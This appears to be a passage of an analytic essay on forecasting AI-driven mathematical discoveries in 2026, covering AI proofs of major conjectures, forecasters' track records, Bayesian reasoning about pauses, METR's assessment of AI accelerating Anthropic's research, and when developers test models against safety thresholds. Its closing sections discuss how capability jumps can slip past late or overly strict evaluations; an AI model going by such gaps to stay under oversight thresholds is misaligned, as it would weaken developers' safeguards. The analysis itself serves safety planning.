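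The first follow-ups to the November proof were mostly attempts to shorten and explain it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version that cut the proof from 17 million lines of Lean to about 76,000 (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Baiying Liu's *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) then used Sernau's arrangement to give a conventional proof that doesn't rely on the Lean code. These follow-ups matter a great deal to mathematicians, but they shouldn't count towards b because they don't solve further open problems.

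### Fluid flow and a common ancestor

Two results can also appear close together because both grew out of a third. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown that the speed of a fluid can become infinite under a rough outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge extended their approach to smooth forces. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made the extension possible.

OpenAI published its own result for a smooth force in September. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes equations used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. For the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model had used totally different means. If, as OpenAI maintains, the pair's work did not influence its proof, the resemblance may come from earlier published work that both groups used. Someone else's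 progress did affect the timing, because the rumour of it had prompted OpenAI's attempt.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof without an outside force came ten weeks after OpenAI announced its easier result. The pair's own earlier work is a more likely source than OpenAI's proof, but a statistical model that used only the dates could not distinguish the two and might count OpenAI's result as the cause.

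### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists had already connected hundreds of other problems to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation in October had immediate consequences. The connection is usually a reduction, which translates one problem into another. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the new algorithms for 3-SAT automatically give subexponential algorithms for Vertex Cover, Independent Set and many other standard problems. The new algorithms don't obviously help when the solution has to be a connected network, because a natural translation of that requirement into 3-SAT turns n variables into about n log n, which cancels the gain in speed.

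*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes that the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis is also false. Either October proof refutes it when combined with a known reduction, although neither October paper mentions it.

In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced a simpler refutation, an 18-page proof described by Cook (2026) in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They say the main ideas were their own but that they used Astra extensively. OpenAI had released Astra in early September, seven weeks before the first refutations appeared, so we don't need a new model release to explain the timing of this proof. By November, Mazor and Pass knew that the hypothesis was false and could study two arguments against it.

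The refutation also undermined existing results. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, estimate that the hypothesis supported hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds, which are results that a problem can't be solved faster than a certain speed. They show how to rebuild such arguments on a weaker assumption, which allows the new algorithms but rules out much faster ones. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) uses a different assumption. Until someone repairs a lower bound, the question it seemed to answer is open again, so solving one problem can reopen many others. Some of the papers that followed in November repaired older theorems.

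### Telling a cluster from a stronger model

Suppose ten solutions appear in a month that usually brings two. If a new model found them separately, they are ten pieces of evidence that it is stronger. If one solution introduced a technique that led to the other nine, they are closer to one piece of evidence, and the burst will probably end once people have applied the technique to the problems it fits. The monthly total is the same in both cases, and a later decline doesn't show which one occurred, because a stronger model also slows down as it uses up the problems within its reach.

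The content of the solutions is more informative. Results in a cluster usually share a technique, cite one another and come from the same or closely related fields. A generally stronger model should also solve problems in unrelated fields.

By this test, most of OpenAI's October release was not a cluster. Its 372 problems came from most areas of mathematics. Leech and colleagues describe some links between results. The four papers mentioned earlier cite the 7/8 theorem, and the proof about equations with solutions in fractions depends on two other new results in the release. There are probably more links among the 722 manuscripts, but a single discovery could hardly have led to solutions in so many unrelated fields, so the breadth of the release is good evidence that the model is capable.

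None of these signs is reliable alone. The unit distance disproof applied ideas from number theory to geometry, so a cluster can cross fields. Authors may cite a famous recent theorem without needing it, and a rumour that prompts an attempt leaves no citation.

An experiment could give a clearer answer. Researchers would take a model whose training data predate both results, block its access to the web, and run it repeatedly on the later problem with and without the earlier proof. If it succeeded much more often with the proof, the technique helped. In a third set of runs, they could tell the model only that somebody had solved the problem, to measure the effect of the news. GPT-5.2 did poorly when told that a problem was unsolved, which hints that such news can affect models as well as people.

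## What people predicted during earlier pauses and bursts

People who followed AI mathematics in 2025 and 2026 had no controlled experiments on which to base their forecasts. Some said what they expected and by when, so we can compare their forecasts with what had happened by 5 December 2026.

### Daniel Litt's bet and its revisions

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, a sceptic, gave numerical predictions and revised them in public. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that were as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to a human expert's. Litt offered 3-to-1 odds, which implied a 25% chance that AI would succeed.

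That July, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Willison (2025) quotes Litt's answer to whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon: "Obviously not." The proof came 16 months later. Litt had added that some of the obstacles to AI research might fall soon or might already have fallen.

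In January 2026 he told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as a middling or easy IMO problem, which a strong student could do in a couple of hours. He expected AI to solve more "mildly interesting" conjectures, meaning ones that somebody had stated in print, cared about and ideally spent a few hours on.

| Litt's expectation in January 2026 | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
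|---|---|
| AI will quite likely resolve many mildly interesting conjectures on its own within a year | Correct within months |
| The inverse Galois problem for the group M23 would yield to a "Manhattan project" | A team of mathematicians using AI solved it in August |
| About a 15% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years | Alpöge and Claude proved it in November |
| AI will solve no Millennium Prize problem autonomously within ten years | Wrong, unless "autonomously" rules out any human direction |
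| People and machines together will solve at most one Millennium problem within ten years | They solved two within a year |
| At least a 25% chance that AI writes papers of the highest quality by 2030 | Undecided, but Litt soon expected to lose the bet |

Spreading the 15% evenly over ten years gives about a 1.4% chance of a proof by 20 November 2026. Litt said that AI progress had hardly changed his estimate, so he was mainly forecasting what human mathematicians would do. But he was right to think that a proof should resemble the one for curves over finite fields, since Alpöge and Claude's proof descends from Stepanov's argument for those curves.

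Litt's main reason for caution was that models couldn't do tasks that take a person six months. He expected them to produce high-quality mathematics around the time they could do software projects of that length. But OpenAI's October results each took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average. A model may need only hours for a problem that would take a person months, so the human time was a poor guide to when models would succeed.

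Litt soon changed his mind. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as saying in February, "I now expect to lose this bet." The Erdős editors marked only eight problems as resolved that month, and the unit distance disproof did not come until three months later. By September, in *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), he called some results impressive but thought that models still struggled to build theories and identify the right questions.

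### Judgements about what was out of reach

In February 2026, Scientific American reported that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems". The public evidence supported this, since AI had mostly helped with the Erdős problems by searching the literature. The unit distance conjecture was disproved in May.

Several mathematicians made a more modest prediction in the same article, that 2026 would be the year major journals first accepted results with AI as a stated contributor. Because peer review is slow, this prediction could fail even if AI proved a major result that year.

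Tao's early remarks about the long tail and the "Mount Everests" are harder to score, because he was describing the models available then and didn't say when their limits would be overcome. Calling the remarks failed forecasts would be unfair, but anyone who used them to predict the rest of the year would have been far too pessimistic.

The same is true of Bloom's comment in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). He said at the end of May that AI did much better at some types of mathematics than others, and that as far as he knew it had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract field. The October release covered most areas of mathematics, so AI's performance had become less uneven by then, though we can't conclude anything from this about category theory in particular.

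In that article, François Charton of Axiom Math called theory building "completely out of reach right now" and predicted that breakthroughs of that kind would depend on mathematicians for some time. He may still be right. Claude's long chain of theta lifts looks like a new technique, but a new technique inside a proof is a smaller advance than a new theory that other mathematicians adopt, and it will take years to see what they adopt.

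### Optimists who gave a deadline

Early in 2026, An predicted in *Forward looking* that by the end of the year AI agents would be better than the median professional mathematician at both writing and checking research-level proofs in ordinary language. The prediction about writing looks right after the autumn's results. The one about checking is less clear, because Lean did much of the checking for the most famous results and An had excluded Lean from the forecast. Scoring it properly would require a contest in which mathematicians and models checked the same proofs.

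Mo Putera, who had been following the VibeMathed database, gave even odds in August that AI would solve a problem as significant as the Collatz conjecture by the end of 2026. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you eventually reach 1. It scores about 80 on VibeMathed's scale, while AI's best result at that point, the Jacobian counterexample, scored 65.

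Putera's forecast arguably came true within a month, with the September result on fluid flow, since the scale places the Navier–Stokes problem at 85 to 90. The November result on the Riemann hypothesis, which the scale places at 100, settled the question. A single success can't show that 50% was the right probability, but the forecast was easy to score because Putera had picked a threshold and a deadline. He declined to forecast the Millennium problems because he hadn't thought about them enough.

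The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki made a much bolder prediction that month. He forecast that a rate of at least 1,000 proofs a month, and growing, would produce "at least a million proven conjectures and solved open problems" by the end of the year (quoted in Cunningham and Rush, 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?*). He also expected about 99% of current questions to be solved.

Starting from 1,000 results in August, the monthly number would have had to grow more than fivefold every month for the total to reach a million by the end of December. The number of papers with substantive AI use was roughly doubling each month that summer. At that rate, there would have been 31,000 results over the five months, about 3% of the forecast.

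With less than four weeks of the year left, the known batches add up to a few thousand results. VibeMathed had 510 in August, OpenAI published work on 372 problems in October, and volunteers reported 2,400 solutions from Left to Solve in November. People had solved under a third of the 300 most-discussed problems, not 99%. Naskręcki's figure of 1,000 a month may well have been right for November, but only because of a website with many small problems. He also didn't say what counts as a conjecture, and a program could generate and prove a million easy statements without advancing mathematics much.

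### The night before the Riemann proof

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 2035 just before the proof was announced, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Many Metaculus forecasters don't keep their predictions up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but nothing in the record suggests that they expected a proof in 2026.

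Claude did no better when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within 40 days, given a certain amount of effort. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. If Metaculus forecasters thought a proof by 2035 was as likely as not, spreading that chance evenly gives about 0.8% for any 40-day period, so Claude was more sceptical than a forecast that was itself wrong by years. It later recognised that its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about a proof in the next 40 days if they have heard that one exists.

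The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that somebody at a dinner on 19 November asked him whether an AI proof was "still several more years" away. He replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more, because AI had already confined the zeros to a strip around the critical line. Alpöge's timeline ends three days earlier, on 16 November, so the result was already finished, but not public, when the guest asked.

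The chance implied by real-money markets that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 then rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% had been too low. He also thinks the market's 16% chance of a verified solution by the end of 2026 is too high. The problem was still open on 5 December.

### Discovery rates in three domains

On 14 August 2026 Cunningham, who also co-wrote the apple-picking model, and Rush compared the pace of discovery in software security, mathematics and optimisation. They looked for a change in the trend around January 2026, whether or not anyone had credited AI. They had AI agents collect and analyse the data, and audited it themselves.

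The rise was sharpest in reported software vulnerabilities.

| Source of reports | All of 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

Only 1.3% of Microsoft's 2026 reports mention AI, so the totals don't show how much of the rise AI caused. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, all reported flaws rose by 45%, while one database recorded a 10% rise in flaws that attackers are known to use. That gap may narrow, since attacks can come long after a report. Counting solved conjectures has a similar problem, because the total can rise much faster than the number of results that matter.

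In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush thought an acceleration was likely but hard to measure. They checked five established lists of problems and found three AI-assisted solutions in 2026: the Jacobian counterexample and two results from the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 problems. People had previously solved just under two of Green's problems a year. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, nobody had recorded a solution since 2024. The Erdős data showed a clear increase, but part of it dated from 2024 and Cunningham and Rush couldn't explain it.

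They considered the Millennium problems too few to show anything, yet two had been solved by late November. On such a short list, an acceleration becomes visible only after the event people wanted to predict.

The third domain was optimisation, where they followed seven records.

| Record | What it measures | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year, none credited to AI |
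| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial problem-solving program | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known answers to a public set of planning problems | Largest waves in 2019 and 2020 |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed Wikipedia file | No new record since October 2023 |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
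| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | Five AI contributions, a fairly small share of the total gain |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | Growth in the work needed to multiply large tables of numbers | A fall of 0.0024 since 2010 |

None of the seven showed a clear acceleration. This puzzled Cunningham and Rush, because a January paper had reported improving the best known answers to all five optimisation problems tested, at trivial cost. They suggested several possible explanations, including differences in spending and difficulty, companies keeping their improvements secret, and worse data. They also stressed that they could see only public discoveries.

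### The matrix multiplication exponent

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ operations. The exponent ω is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, lists the record upper bounds since 1969. A selection shows how slow progress had become:

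| Date | Best upper bound on ω |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 |
| 1979 | 2.7799 |
| 1981 | 2.522 |
| 1986 | 2.479 |
| 1990 | 2.375477 |
| 2010 | 2.37369 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 |

Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues set the August record in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026). They solved a version of the underlying optimisation problem with about 7 million adjustable numbers, up from 25,000, and used Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve to improve their search. This lowered the bound by 0.000162.

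Then OpenAI's models found another approach. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) dates an upper bound below 2.258 to late September and one of 9/4, or 2.25, to 2 October, though these may be the dates of the manuscripts rather than of their release. On 24 November OpenAI published the matching lower bound, which shows that no method can do better and that the exponent is exactly 9/4. That settled the question 102 days after Cunningham and Rush had found no acceleration in progress on it.

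The drop from 2.371177 to 2.25 was about 28 times as large as all the previous progress since 1990. At the average pace of those 36 years, a drop that large would have taken about a thousand years.

People could follow the new argument quickly. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the upper bound on 27 October. Three days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave a constructive proof, whereas OpenAI's argument had shown only that a suitable method exists.

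### What a flat series can tell a forecaster

Cunningham and Rush were right that the record they had showed no acceleration, and they didn't forecast that it would stay flat. It would have been a mistake to infer from their finding that no jump would come soon.

The flat series was a good guide to further progress by the laser method, which every improvement in the previous 40 years had relied on. Zadeh's paper of 6 October refined the method again and lowered the bound by another 0.00001776. Such small gains show that a method is nearing its limit, but not whether a better one exists.

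The older part of the series was more informative about large drops. The bound had fallen by more than 0.1 twice since 1969, once between 1979 and 1981 and once between 1986 and 1990. Two such drops in 57 years is about one every 28 years. At that rate, a 36-year stretch without one has a probability of about 28%, so the absence of large drops since 1990 was weak evidence that they were over. The same rate gives about a 1% chance of a drop in any 102 days. That is low, but a straight line through the recent points would have made such a drop look practically impossible.

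The base rate also came from a period when only people were working on the problem. A forecaster in August could have raised that rate because AI was proving well-known conjectures in other areas. Cunningham and Rush made this less obvious by putting the exponent under optimisation, with chess programs and solver speeds. Improving the record requires proving a theorem, so the exponent had more in common with the mathematical problems, where they did think an acceleration was likely.

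Secrecy probably doesn't explain why the series was flat in August. The model behind OpenAI's October collection began training on 28 August, two weeks after the comparison. If that model found the new bound, even someone with complete access to OpenAI's results on the day the comparison came out might have seen nothing unusual.

The series will now stay flat for good, because nobody can improve on an exact answer. A chart of the record alone doesn't show whether a method has stalled, the problem has been solved, or nobody is working on it.

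### Patterns in the errors

Sceptics mostly underestimated how hard a problem AI would solve, and the boldest optimist overestimated how many problems it would solve. One success is enough to set a new record for difficulty, while a million solutions need a million successful attempts and some way to check them. A forecaster in August could consistently have expected AI to solve a Millennium problem but only a few thousand problems in total by the end of the year, and would have been close to right.

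Sceptics made larger errors because they judged AI by its public models. In February, while people were judging AI's prospects by public chatbots, an internal OpenAI model was solving about half of the First Proof problems. But access to internal models wouldn't have corrected every forecast, because some of the models that produced the autumn's results didn't exist yet.

A handful of well-known examples is a poor basis for estimating the size of these errors, because people remember forecasts for how they turned out. After the Riemann proof, a commenter on Aaronson's blog reported winning a one-cent bet that somebody would resolve the hypothesis by the end of 2027, but didn't name the loser. If 200 people each make a bold forecast with a 5% chance of coming true, about ten will be right, and those ten have the most reason to bring up their forecasts afterward.

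People also remember sceptical forecasts selectively. They remember "Obviously not" because of what happened to the Riemann hypothesis. In the same January discussion, Litt said that mathematicians had essentially no ideas for proving two other Millennium problems, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Both are still open, and few people will quote that remark. If we scored the sceptics only on problems that AI has since solved, they would be wrong every time.

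## How to forecast from a burst or a pause

Assuming that the latest month's rate of progress would continue would have misled a forecaster after nearly every burst and pause so far. It is better to first ask why the burst or pause happened, because the possible explanations predict different results for tests that somebody could run now.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table, the old model is the strongest one people were using when the burst ended.

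| Explanation for the pause | Old model, same list, larger budget | New model, same list, same budget | Old model, list nobody has searched | Spread of the next solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old model has solved what it can on this list | Very few solutions | Depends on how many problems are just beyond the old model | Many, at about the original rate | The fields the new list covers |
| The field is waiting for a stronger model | Very few | Many, soon after people start using it | Few, unless the list is easier | Many unrelated fields |
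| People have stopped trying | Many | Many, but the old model could have found most of them | Many | The fields people choose to work on |
| Developers are holding results back | Few, if a stronger internal model found them | Many, if the new model is the one that found them | No clear prediction | Many fields on the same date |
| One technique caused the burst and people have finished applying it | Few | Few, unless the new model is also stronger | Few, unless the technique applies | One or two fields, with shared methods |

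Running the old model with a larger budget is the cheapest test, and it distinguishes a lack of effort from most of the other explanations. It can't distinguish between the explanations in the first two rows, so the unsearched list is needed too. On the hard Erdős problems, about $180,000 of extra spending brought only two more solutions, while the volunteers on Left to Solve reported thousands from a fresh list. Those results fit the first row, although they came from different models and very different problems.

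The fourth row is the hardest to test without access to the internal model, because outsiders can only wait for the developer to publish or release it.

### Updating on two quiet months

Suppose a burst ends and two months pass with no notable results. Progress may have stalled, or a company may already have stronger, unreleased models. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each explanation is. For each one, we choose a prior probability and the chance of seeing two quiet months if it were true. We multiply these two numbers, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

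In an illustrative example, a forecaster starts with a 30% chance of a stall and a 70% chance of continued progress. The chance of two quiet months is 80% in a stall, but only 20% if progress continues and developers publish promptly. Multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for a stall and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for continued progress, so after two quiet months the probability of a stall rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%.

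Suppose that even if progress continues, developers might hold back their results for the whole two months. If they did, the public record would show no more results than it would in a stall.

| Chance that developers hold results back | Chance of two quiet months if progress continues | Probability of a stall afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 63% |
| 20% | 32% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 100% | 80% | 30% |

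In the last row the forecaster learns nothing from the silence.

The known delays are short. OpenAI published its fluid-flow proof three days after finding it, and Alpöge announced the Riemann proof four days after the end of his timeline. Some of the results in OpenAI's October release had waited at least 15 days. Given these delays, even 20% may be too high an estimate of the chance of a two-month delay. But these are all published results, and developers may be holding back others for longer.

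A third quiet month should count as weaker evidence of a stall than the first two, because a single cause, such as a developer withholding results or a catalogue's editors falling behind, can explain all three. A forecaster who treated the months as independent would soon be nearly certain of a stall. The choice of record also matters, since the Erdős database was at its quietest while OpenAI was publishing 372 results.

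### A forecast in three parts

To forecast the next six months, we can estimate how many new model generations will arrive, the chance that each brings a burst, and how large a burst would be. If a generation arrives every two months and each has a 40% chance of bringing a burst, the chance of at least one burst from the three generations is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

That figure is a little too high because we don't know the release schedule or the 40% chance of a burst for certain. If model generations arrive at random, with three expected in six months, the chance of at least one burst falls to 70%. If the schedule is fixed but the chance of a burst is equally likely to be 20% or 60% for all three models, it falls to 71%. A burst near the end of the six months may also not be published until after they end.

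The 40% is uncertain because there are few releases to estimate it from. Five releases set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between December 2025 and June 2026, and two of them (40%) preceded or fell in a two-month period with more than 40 newly resolved Erdős problems. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%, which would put the six-month chance of a burst anywhere from about 15% to over 99%.

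For the size, suppose that a catalogue gains five solutions in an ordinary month, and that a burst adds 20 with 60% probability, 60 with 30% probability and 300 with 10% probability. With three generations and a 40% chance of a burst from each, the six-month forecast is:

| | Solutions in six months |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 30 |
| Median | 70 |
| Mean | 102 |
| 90th percentile | 330 |

The upper end of the range is much further from the median than the lower end, because one very large burst can multiply the total, while the worst outcome is six ordinary months.

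Extrapolating from an ordinary month gives a forecast of 30, which the total would exceed 78% of the time. Extrapolating from a month with a burst of 60 gives a forecast of 390, which the total would reach only about 3% of the time.

The Erdős counts show the same weakness in practice.

| Latest month | Count that month | Six times that count | Actual total for the next six months |
|---|---|---|---|
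| October 2025 | 28 | 168 | 90 |
| November 2025 | 3 | 18 | 106 |
| December 2025 | 21 | 126 | 88 |
| January 2026 | 28 | 168 | 72 |
| February 2026 | 8 | 48 | 69 |
| March 2026 | 8 | 48 | 75 |

Extrapolation was too high after every busy month and too low after every quiet one, missing by 58 on average. Using the average of all the months so far would have reduced the average miss to 35. These six-month periods overlap, so they provide less evidence than six separate tests would.

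A long average misses growth. VibeMathed gained about 17 results a month in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate it would have added about 74 between the end of March and 9 August, but it added 444. Even if some of that rise came from editors filling in the record, a forecaster should allow for a rate well above the average.

The range is also lopsided because, in this part of the curve, each step up in ability adds more problems than the last. In the earlier example of 1,000 problems with a bell curve of difficulty, a model at −1.75 could solve 40 of them. A model one step weaker could solve 23, and a model one step stronger could solve 67. A forecaster who is off by one step would therefore miss the count by 17 on the low side or 27 on the high side.

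### Whether the steps are getting closer together

So far the forecast assumes that new generations keep arriving at the same pace. The five record-setting releases between December 2025 and June 2026 were 45 days apart on average, compared with 53 days from September 2024 to June 2026. The average of four gaps could easily differ that much by chance, so the release dates are little evidence of a change in pace.

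METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a view from inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

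METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the truth were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

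METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

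METR's independence also affects how far to trust the result. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free tokens. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

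### A jump or a faster pace

Forecasters need to know whether Anthropic's models made one large jump or are now improving at a faster rate. A jump raises the starting point for the next forecast but leaves the old rate in place. A faster rate makes every later improvement larger or brings it sooner.

On METR's chart, the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models on the chart rule this out because they continue to improve quickly after the jump. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a line about 1.6 times as steep as before, and found that this also fitted well. METR's evidence counts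 against a jump with no change of pace, but not against a jump followed by faster progress.

On Anthropic's index, dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. If METR's ratio of 1.9 is right, the old rate was about 15 points a year. Over the next six months, the index would rise about 15 points at the new rate but only about eight at the old one.

nostalgebraist objects to the explanation rather than the measurement. OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much with the research. Anthropic may simply have had the same gain from training its models to reason, but a year later. If so, the new pace could last without getting any faster. METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025 is compatible with part of this objection, but METR still thinks AI explains most of the current acceleration, and its reasons are among the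 redactions.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) considers what would follow if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If that compute and their labour matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

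When AI speeds up research, the easy improvements run out sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain that staff report informally. If better models keep increasing that gain quickly enough, each generation will take less time to develop than the last. Cotra's extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but it depends on assumptions about compute and diminishing returns that nobody has tested at this scale.

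Cunningham and Shetty allow for the opposite result. In their model, growth sustains itself only if each doubling in the length of task an agent can handle leads to more than one doubling in the next generation. They also expect agents to find it particularly hard to improve pretraining, because testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

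If the pace of progress doubled, Anthropic could keep its usual release schedule and double the improvement in each model, which would make the bursts larger and leave the pauses as long as before. But Anthropic already makes smaller steps internally. dprkay noticed two unreleased models in METR's chart that seem to be different versions of models Anthropic had released. Each differs from its public counterpart by about 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

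If people tried every such version on open problems, the pauses could disappear. Suppose new versions arrive at random and people find solutions with each one for 30 days. With a new version every 60 days on average, 61% of days would fall in a pause. That share would drop to 14% with one every 15 days, and to 1% with one a week. Progress would then look steady to an outsider, even though people still found solutions with each version for only 30 days.

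A real pause would then be more informative. In the earlier example, two quiet months had a 20% chance if progress continued and developers published promptly. If faster releases cut that chance to 5%, the same two months would raise the probability of a stall from 30% to 87%.

### When to test models

Developers use capability tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A safety threshold is a level of capability or progress at which a developer has committed to strengthening its safeguards. If capability increases in steps, the timing of a test matters almost as much as its content.

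Testing only at release can be too late. OpenAI's fluid-flow proof came from a model that was still in training, and the company hadn't released it a month later. Developers should test at fixed points in training and before each large internal use, as well as before release.

Pachocki proposes pretraining loss as a shared measure for this purpose, since a developer can calculate it long before its product is finished. As Kaplan describes the proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

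A limit on loss alone would not cover improvements made later in training, such as the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. That gain equals more than a year and a half of progress at the rate since September 2024. Companies would also have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica's summary of Anthropic's reply notes that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. A developer needs to test the model at least once more after reinforcement learning, and again when it gives the model better tools or a much larger budget.

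Thresholds also need a margin for progress between tests. At 14 points a year, a model tested every two months would gain a little over two points between tests, but o1 alone gained six points in December 2024. A developer that wants safeguards in place before its models reach a score of 180 should therefore add them at about 174, or lower if it expects faster progress. If progress stays on trend, a six-point margin means the safeguards arrive about five months early.

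Anthropic's own threshold shows why a narrow margin causes trouble. Cotra explains that it applies when the company observes or expects capability to improve twice as fast as before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI is a plausible cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

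Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A warning triggered when the upper end of the estimate's range reached 2 would have come earlier, but this rule would also produce more false alarms.

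In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research by itself. It recommended indicators that would give earlier notice, and larger, better-worded staff surveys. But METR's own staff had not expected much acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

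A test can also fail to show a coming jump because it is too strict. The four models that scored zero on Bloom's 68 hard problems may have differed widely in how close they were to solving one. Evaluators could give partial credit, allow repeated attempts, and include easier problems of the same kind, so that scores start to rise before models solve the hard ones. They should also use compute budgets like those inside the companies. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that developers run their models with around 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do.

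### The case for smooth trends

A simpler method is to draw a line through the capability scores and extend it. This has worked well for general ability, since GPT-6 Astra was close to Epoch AI's trend line and even Claude Fable 5.2 was inside the prediction interval.

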